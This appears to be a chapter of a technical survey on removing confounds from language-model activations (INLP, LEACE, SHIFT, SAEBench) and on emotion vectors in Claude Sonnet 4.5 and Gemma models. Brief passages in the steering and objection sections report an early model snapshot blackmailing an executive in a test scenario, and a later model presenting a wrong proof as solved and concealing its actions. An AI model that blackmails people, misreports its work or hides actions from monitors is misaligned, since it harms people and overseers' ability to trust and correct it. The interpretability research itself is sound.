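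LEACE usually uses an oblique projection, which can preserve more of the concept than a perpendicular one. In the earlier example, where the directions have a cosine of 0.7, perpendicular projection deletes everything along (1, 0), including the part that comes from grief. If the stories are crossed and the noise is negligible, LEACE can use the second coordinate to calculate how much of the first comes from grief. It then subtracts only the topic's share and leaves the difference between grief and joy intact. Noise makes this calculation less exact, so some of the concept is lost.

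If the nuisance variable has k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. On gender in biographies, an older method called RLACE nearly matched LEACE but took around a hundred times as long. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor optimized to recover the attribute and a transformation optimized to prevent this.

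A researcher who has no labels for the confound can collect texts that lack the concept, such as emotionally neutral ones, and compute the principal components of their activations. The leading components should reflect subject, format and style rather than emotion, so the researcher projects them out of the emotional texts' activations. Sofroniew and colleagues do this for their emotion vectors. The method removes whatever varies most in the neutral texts, which may not be the confound. If those texts rarely mention funerals, for example, the funeral direction may survive. Projecting out a component that overlaps with the concept removes part of the concept too. The researcher must also choose how many components to remove.

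| Method | Labels needed to find the directions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | The nuisance, for every text used | Nothing in advance, but it continues until new linear probes fail |
| LEACE | The nuisance, for every text used | Equal mean activations for every value of the nuisance, in those texts |
| Components of texts without the concept | Only a judgement that these texts lack the concept | Nothing about any particular nuisance |

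None of the three needs labels for the texts that the researcher analyses afterwards.

### What survives a linear guarantee

Two topics can have the same mean along an axis but different distributions. Suppose half of the funeral stories lie at 2 and half at −2, while all the wedding stories lie at 0. Both topics have a mean of 0, so a linear probe can't use this axis to tell them apart, but squaring the values separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small neural network could still recover the gender of words with 85.0 percent accuracy after the linear classifier had fallen to chance. K-means and sparse autoencoders aren't linear either, so a search without labels may still find the topic in activations from which LEACE has erased it.

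*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a version of nullspace projection that uses nonlinear probes. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. They note that erasers fitted to one family of nonlinear functions have not worked well against other families.

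Even with linear probes, erasure has another limitation when the texts used to fit the eraser are confounded. The table uses the activations from the earlier four-story example, but grief and funerals now go together in 90 percent of the texts.

| Story | Share of texts | Activation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief at a funeral | 45% | (3, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Joy at a funeral | 5% | (3, −1) | (0, −1.8) |
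| Grief at a wedding | 5% | (−3, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| Joy at a wedding | 45% | (−3, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

The mean of the funeral stories is (3, 0.8), where the second coordinate is 0.8 because most of the stories are about grief. LEACE removes the whole mean, including the 0.8 due to grief. The result here is the same as subtracting each topic's mean, so both topics now have a mean of zero. But the second coordinate, which used to measure only grief, now also depends on topic. Moving a story of grief from a wedding to a funeral lowers this coordinate from 1.8 to 0.2, a drop equal to 80 percent of the average gap between grief and joy on balanced texts.

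*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes between hiding an attribute over the whole dataset and hiding it within each class of the main task. It also notes that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the two groups have equal means. In the example, the second coordinate still ranks funeral stories above wedding stories with an AUROC of 0.81. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and the concept's labels. Here it would widen the remaining gap between grief and joy, but grief at a funeral and grief at a wedding would still be separated.

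A similar problem occurs in real data. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. Erasing gender from the activations lowered its accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical difference between how often it recognised women and men of the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but also raised the difference to 0.158. This would happen if gender could still be read from the activations within a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in each round of INLP they trained the gender probe on people from one randomly chosen profession. Klein's erasure also worked within each concept class. Both remedies need labels for the concept as well as the nuisance.

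### Removing sparse features by hand

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that needs no labels for the confound. It requires sparse autoencoders for the language model and a classifier, built on that model, that may rely on the confound. The researcher finds the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy, and a person inspects the texts on which each feature is most active and the words it makes more likely. The researcher then zeroes out the features that the person considers irrelevant to the task, and can retrain the classifier on the same texts without them.

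Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found 67 features that mattered to the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows the percentage of its answers that matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

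| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. After retraining, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced texts. LEACE could not have done this with the same biographies, because their gender and profession labels are identical, so erasing one erases the other. SHIFT avoids this problem by using outside information. The person choosing the features interprets them on general text, where not all women are nurses, and already knows the difference between gender and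 profession.

Marks and colleagues stress that nobody has to know the confound in advance. This is an advantage, but a person still has to recognise the confound when they see it, and gender is among the easiest to recognise. In a study of grief, a feature for coffins would be easy to reject, but a feature for grief at a funeral would be harder to deal with, because keeping it would leave the confound in and removing it would take out part of the concept. The experiment also used only one small model and a choice between two professions.

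*SAEBench* turned the idea into an automatic score for comparing sparse autoencoders, using labels instead of a human judge. Its spurious correlation removal test trains a probe on confounded texts, then sets to zero a fixed number of features, usually 20, associated with the unwanted attribute. The score measures how much the probe's accuracy on the intended concept improves. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, did best on Gemma-2-2B. Most other designs did worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. *SAEBench* suggests that larger dictionaries split the unwanted attribute over more features. Removing more features didn't make up for the difference.

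Later evidence casts doubt on the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), by one of the researchers behind *SAEBench*, applied the test to artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. When the test removed ten features, a dictionary made of the correct directions scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders, although the score still had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true directions. When the test removed 500 features, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, with ten features removed, the scores of two of four autoencoders declined during training.

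Chanin advises researchers not to use the test. This undermines rankings of autoencoders, including the claim that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well. It undermines SHIFT less, because there a person inspects the features and the result of interest is accuracy on balanced biographies. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher scores on the same test as evidence for a new training method, and those gains are now hard to interpret.

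### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that methods like INLP fail even in favourable conditions. They assume that the nuisance and the concept occupy separate coordinates, and that the nuisance coordinates alone predict the nuisance perfectly. A probe for the nuisance could therefore work without the concept, but they prove that it will still use the concept if it is trained to maximise its margin (the distance between its boundary and the nearest text) and the concept also separates the texts nearest the boundary.

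For example, suppose the first coordinate measures signs of a funeral and the second measures grief. Most stories lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few exceptions, with very strong signs of their topic, lie at (3, −1) or (−3, 1). A funeral probe that uses only the first coordinate and one that adds the two coordinates equally both classify every story correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 1.41, so training yields the second probe. INLP then projects out the diagonal, which moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so after one round nothing distinguishes grief from joy in the ordinary stories.

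Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained only on texts in which the nuisance never varied, so that the classifiers would not rely on it and removing it should leave them unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance was the presence of words like "no" and "never". INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried between these words and contradiction, except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent under the same conditions.

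Stopping the removal early can also make a clean classifier depend on the confound. Kumar and colleagues showed this with artificial texts in which the task label and the nuisance agreed 80 percent of the time. At the round where accuracy first dropped, when a researcher might well stop, changing only the nuisance moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. They recommend running this check on any removal method. Their tests didn't include LEACE, which came later and trains no probe, but the four-story table shows that confounded labels can cause a similar error with it.

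Researchers also use erasure to find out what a model relies on. If performance drops after removal, the model may have needed the attribute, or the removal may have damaged something else. In the same work, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how well it predicted text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between directions. Removing random directions had no effect. With the older method alone, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

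Removing all information about the nuisance is the wrong goal when the concept predicts the nuisance. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give an example with a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One axis encodes singular or plural and the other encodes which verb it is. Erasing the number axis is the right edit, but the verb still reveals the number, so the edit fails a test for leftover information. Only erasing both axes would pass. Similarly, any activation that still encodes grief will reveal something about funerals wherever the two occur together.

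Guerner and colleagues therefore score an eraser on artificial combinations of the two parts, treating them as independent. LEACE scored well on the grammatical number of English verbs. A single direction held much of the information about number, and removing that direction left most other information in place. So erasure can be precise when the attribute is as well defined as grammatical number and has reliable labels.

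### Erasing the confound or changing the texts

INLP and LEACE can only remove a confound that someone has named and labelled. Cluster normalisation and removing the components of neutral texts don't need labels, but researchers who use them can't be sure which attribute they have removed. Writing new texts with a randomly assigned narrator or setting balances even attributes that nobody has labelled. This is the better choice whenever researchers can do it, and the only safe one when the concept and topic nearly always occur together in the available texts.

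Erasure is preferable when the study is about the texts themselves, or when rewriting them would add a new confound, such as a language model's style. It works best if the confound has reliable labels and each of its values occurs with every value of the concept. It also helps after crossing, because topic can still prevent a blind method from finding the concept first.

Researchers with fixed texts can sometimes write a small crossed set, estimate the topic direction from it, and remove that direction from the original texts' activations. Suppose the original grief and joy stories lie at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and topic is completely confounded with emotion. LEACE fitted to these stories would send both to (0, 0). If the topic direction estimated from the crossed set is (1, 0), projecting it out leaves the stories at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so grief and joy remain distinct. This method assumes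 that topic shifts activations in the same way in both sets. Researchers can check this by rewriting a few of the original texts on another topic and testing whether their activations after erasure stay the same.

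## Emotion concepts: a case followed from start to finish

Sofroniew and colleagues combined crossed stories, averaging, projection and principal components to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts and whether those representations affect its behaviour. The structure they found matches human ratings of emotion well, and other researchers have since found much of it in open models. But the team used emotion labels to build the vectors it analysed, so the study is only partly an example of finding concepts without labels.

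### From stories to vectors

The list of 171 emotion words contains many near-synonyms, such as "scared", "frightened" and "terrified". The 100 topics are one-line premises, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing of word and topic, 205,200 in total. The prompt's instructions were to never use the emotion word or a direct synonym, to convey the emotion through things like actions, body language and dialogue, and to mix first-person and third-person narration.

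The team ran the model on these stories and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For most analyses they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then averaged the results across the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.

The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team generated emotionally neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for help, for example with code or a factual question. They then found the leading principal components of the activations on these dialogues, enough to explain half the variance, and projected them out from the vectors.

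| Step | What it helps to control | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing every emotion with every topic | Premises that suit some emotions better than others | Events the writer adds to fit the emotion |
| Banning the emotion word and its synonyms | Direct naming of the emotion | Indirect wording, such as a racing heart |
| Averaging 1,200 stories | Accidents of single stories | Habits that recur whenever the model writes about that emotion |
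| Subtracting the overall mean | Whatever all the stories share, such as being short English fiction | Anything that differs between emotions |
| Projecting out neutral components | Differences in subject and format that also occur in the dialogues | Differences found only in fiction or emotional writing |

The added events are probably the most serious of these problems. A neighbour's plan to install a fence is enough to explain why a character is annoyed, but not why one is grief-stricken, so the writer will probably add a death. Deaths would then accompany grief across all 100 topics, and the grief vector would include them. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the events the same as well as the premise, for example by asking for many different reactions to the same death.

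Crossing has already cancelled the topic effects in the averages, but the emotion vectors may still overlap with directions for subject or format. The projection is meant to reduce this overlap. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuations, but their main findings held without it. They expect that the vectors still contain some confounds from the stories.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* applies the same procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The projection removed 18 percent of the vectors' variance and raised the first component's correlation with human valence ratings from 0.68 to 0.72. The match with human ratings therefore doesn't depend on the projection.

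Sofroniew and colleagues also built vectors from dialogues between two speakers, each with a randomly chosen emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion pointed in similar directions to the story vectors, and the two sets gave similar scores on new texts. The original vectors are therefore less likely to depend on the story format. However, a language model wrote both the stories and the dialogues, so patterns in machine-written prose could affect both sets of vectors.

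### The structure and how blind the search was

The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26 percent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15 percent and runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones. (Labels on some of the paper's figures give 27 and 14 percent.) In a 1977 study, people rated 45 of the same emotions for valence and arousal. Across these 45, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, so the ratings account for about 66 and 44 percent of the variation along the two components. K-means with ten clusters also gave recognisable groups, including one for joy and excitement and another for anger and hostility.

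The valence and arousal ratings were not used in the calculation, so the match with them is evidence of structure that nobody supplied. But this structure was found in averages over many stories, where emotion accounts for a much larger share of the variance than it does among single stories. If the stories vary independently, averaging 1,200 of them divides the variance of the noise by 1,200. Suppose that along some direction emotion has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 100. Emotion then accounts for about 1 percent of the variance among single stories, but 1/(1 + 100/1,200), or about 92 percent, among the averages.

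The result also depends on the choice of words. Principal component analysis gives each vector equal weight, so a list with a dozen words for fear and one for boredom will favour directions that involve fear. The replication in Gemma tested the effect of the list by repeating the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions. In two out of three sets, arousal no longer fell mainly on the second component, and its median correlation with that component dropped from 0.67 to 0.43.

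Sofroniew and colleagues rightly treat the map as only a sanity check. They write that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, "might uncover similar structure". The correlations show that the vectors preserve ordinary relations among emotions, which are already present in how people use the words.

### Checks on other texts

To test the vectors outside fiction, the team wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of fourteen years died that morning, and the user doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. The team measured the model's activation just before its reply, and it generally matched the vector for the message's intended emotion. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, which the team thinks reflects the model's tendency to reply with empathy.

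These messages show that the vectors work without emotion words or a story format. However, each emotion has only one message, so a vector that detected just the subject, such as a death or a job interview, would also pass. The replication's version of this test failed on base Gemma, where the intended emotion didn't score highest for any of the 12 messages. Subtracting each vector's average score over the messages put the intended emotion in the top 15 for every message, but the author chose that correction after seeing the failure and doesn't count it as a result.

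A stronger check changed only one number in the text. A user writes that they have just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, that they feel great, and that they would like help getting more. The two versions showed no clear difference in the model's early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose, most of all just before the reply. Since the topic and all the other words stayed the same, neither topic nor words associated with fear can explain the difference. Another test compared statements that someone was feeling an emotion with statements that they were not. Early layers responded similarly to the emotion word in both versions, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had fallen almost to zero.

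The dose test still leaves one alternative, that the vector represents danger rather than fear, because a higher dose makes the situation both more dangerous and more frightening.

### A classifier that failed on natural text

The story vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked separately for a representation of a character's lasting emotional state, including one the character doesn't show. They generated dialogues, each with an introduction that described a character's emotion. The character then either expressed it, hid it, discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people. They trained one classifier on all five kinds of dialogue to choose among 15 emotions.

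On the held-out 10 percent of dialogues, the classifier was right 71 to 83 percent of the time in four of the conditions and 39 percent on neutral topics. Chance was under 7 percent. But when the team ran it on a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, and scores were very low overall. The team suspects the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts, so any quirk that went with an emotion in training would also have gone with it in the test.

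The story vectors did better on natural text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the highest-scoring passages fitted the emotions. In Gemma, each of the 171 vectors scored its own stories at least one standard deviation above ordinary text, with a median of about two. But for 53 percent of the vectors, the highest-scoring single token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. The same was true of 66 percent of random directions, so part of the problem comes from looking at extremes. A patent for a combustion engine was also among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

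Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear also shared many of their top passages, and the replication describes them as acting like a single detector of racing hearts. They may overlap because the emotions are similar, or because the ban on naming emotions led Claude to use the same few physical signs in every story about fear.

### What steering adds

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). Steering the model by adding the "blissful" vector while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding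 "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated with the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

In another experiment, an AI assistant could use an executive's affair to blackmail him. In one version, an early snapshot of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of attempts. Across the experiment, steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

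These results show that the vectors aren't only a by-product of reading emotional text. But the part of a vector that changes the model's behavior may not be emotion, as with the funeral direction that makes prose mournful. The "desperate" vector could make extreme measures more likely through a direction for having few options left. The 35 preference tests also aren't independent, because the vectors share a strong valence axis, a single direction from bad to good that could produce most of the pattern.

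Steering could help with confounds if researchers first separated them from the concept. For example, they could estimate a direction for death from stories in which people react to a death in many different ways, remove that direction from the grief vector, and steer separately with the death part and the remainder. If only the death part made the model's prose mournful, "grief" would be the wrong name for the original vector.

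### The same map in open models

The replication in Gemma used the original emotions, topics and prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for it because the original ones are not public. The first three components explained 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. None of 5,000 shuffles of the human ratings matched the components as well as the true order did. The estimates are imprecise because only 45 emotions had ratings. Gemma's valence correlation is 0.72, with a 95 percent interval from 0.54 to 0.85, so it can't be distinguished from Claude's 0.81.

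The arousal correlation was almost the same as in Claude, but arousal didn't meet the study's criterion for replication, which required each axis to be stable across layers and across emotion sets of different sizes. Arousal's correlation with the second component was −0.41 at the 26th layer and 0.67 at the 31st. The second and third components have similar variances, so arousal can easily spread over both. At the 31st layer, a combination of the two had a correlation of 0.75 with arousal.

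*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the analysis to six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at each of three sizes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two other open models and varied which of the two wrote the stories. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

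| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All six Gemma 2 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| Token embeddings of those six | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
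| Apertus-8B, best layer | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last four rows give the best of many layers and use a different set of human ratings, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Van der Ben and colleagues also had only nine stories per emotion, so their averages are much noisier. Even so, valence appears in every model. Arousal depends heavily on which model wrote the stories. Both models tested had arousal correlations above 0.4 when Gemma wrote them and no higher than 0.21 when Apertus did. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal.

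The token embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer, are a baseline like Barenholtz's static word vectors. Hollowell averaged them over the stories in the same way as the activations, and valence was already clearly present. In the 27B base model, the cosine similarity between "afraid" and "scared" was 0.96 in the embeddings and 0.99 at the layer used for the main analysis. This partly confirms what Sofroniew and colleagues expected of a simple embedding model. The match with valence is stronger after the network has processed the embeddings, and nearly all of the match with arousal appears only then. However, a style recognisable only when words are combined could produce the same increase.

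Agreement between the six Gemma 2 models doesn't rule out a confound in the stories, because all six were given the same ones. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's emotion vectors to another's using four-fifths of the emotions, then used it to predict the rest. In every pair of models, the typical prediction was closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170. But maps between the models' token embeddings were even more accurate, identifying every held-out emotion. So two models' emotion vectors can match in this test because the stories contain the same words.

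### Fitting the axes to ratings

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found the two axes by a supervised method. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts and asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal. They then searched for the combination of principal components that best reproduced the ratings. If Z contains the vectors' positions on the leading components and y the centred ratings, the weights β minimise

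‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

where λ discourages large weights.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component alone correlated at 0.89 with the valence ratings, and the fitted axis at 0.97. No single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal, but the fitted axis reached 0.87. The unsupervised result indicates that valence is the largest difference among the emotion vectors, while the fitted axes indicate only that some combination of components reproduces the ratings. A close fit is not very surprising with 27 emotions and several adjustable weights.

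A harder test used human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the lack of context for single words. They had difficulty finding arousal without supervision, as did the replication in Gemma, where the second component usually stopped tracking arousal once the analysis covered only 27 emotions. A supervised fit for arousal on the full set in Gemma reached 0.89. Arousal can be read from the vectors in both studies, but whether it appears as a component depends on which words are analyzed.

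### An objection to the 171 words

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that vectors built from 171 human emotion words can't reveal how the model itself organises situations. Suppose the emotion vectors cover only the first two of three dimensions, and the third represents whether someone is monitoring the model. Every emotion vector would then give the activations (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) the same score. A researcher using only these vectors would miss the difference in monitoring.

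Peiris proposes that the model mainly represents features of the situation, such as how many options remain and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, emotion vectors would partly capture these features, and steering with the vectors would work indirectly, through those features. One piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Activation of the model's "desperate" vector rose as it struggled with an impossible proof, then fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activation of its "satisfied" vector rose as it presented the result, although the proof was wrong. Peiris thinks a change of situation explains this better than an emotion does. But people also feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so this evidence doesn't strongly favour either account.

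The report on Mythos Preview also compared the emotion vectors with a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe code. The closest emotion vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with this feature, so each emotion vector alone accounts for less than 2 percent of the feature's squared length. All 171 together could account for more, but the low similarity supports Peiris's point that relevant features can lie largely outside the emotion directions.

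Sofroniew and colleagues partly answer this in the original paper. They write that the same method could extract many other concepts, and that emotion is certainly not the only cause of behaviour such as blackmail. The crossed design also helps. Every emotion appears with the same 100 premises, so the vectors can't simply represent the premises, although they could still represent the circumstances that Claude added to make each emotion plausible.

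Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Anthropic had analysed these episodes only with sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions of activations. If the emotion vectors stayed inactive while the features for concealment were active, the vectors would clearly fail to capture something important. If both were active, the emotion vectors could still be tracking the situation rather than an emotion. A better test of that possibility would use stories in which calm people face danger and frightened people are safe.

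### The same stories without emotion labels

In a truly blind version of the study, researchers would compute one activation for each of the 205,200 stories, subtract each topic's mean, and look for components or clusters without grouping the stories by emotion. They would choose the layer and the number of components in advance, and would use the emotion labels only after the components or clusters had been found.

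If researchers averaged the stories' positions along a component by emotion and correlated the 171 averages with valence ratings, the correlation could be high even for a component that had little to do with emotion. The prompt asked for both first-person and third-person stories in every batch, so a component might mainly separate those two kinds, with emotion accounting for only 1 percent of its variance. Averaging 1,200 stories per emotion would remove most of the difference in narration and might leave a clear correlation with valence. Researchers should therefore also report how much of a component's variance across individual stories emotion accounts for.

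The same analysis should then be run on text embeddings of the stories from a separate model. If valence were equally clear there, the result would be evidence about the stories, not about anything particular to Claude or Gemma. If valence were clearer in the activations, the model's processing would have made it more prominent than a general summary of the text does. Repeating both analyses on stories by a different writer would show whether the structure depends on Claude's writing habits.

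Sofroniew and colleagues, the replication, van der Ben and colleagues, Hollowell, and Sun and colleagues all average by emotion before looking for components, so none of them has run this experiment. The comparison with token embeddings comes closest, but it also averages by emotion and uses fixed token vectors instead of a text-embedding model. Hollowell has published activations and some data for individual stories, so part of the experiment may be possible without regenerating the stories.
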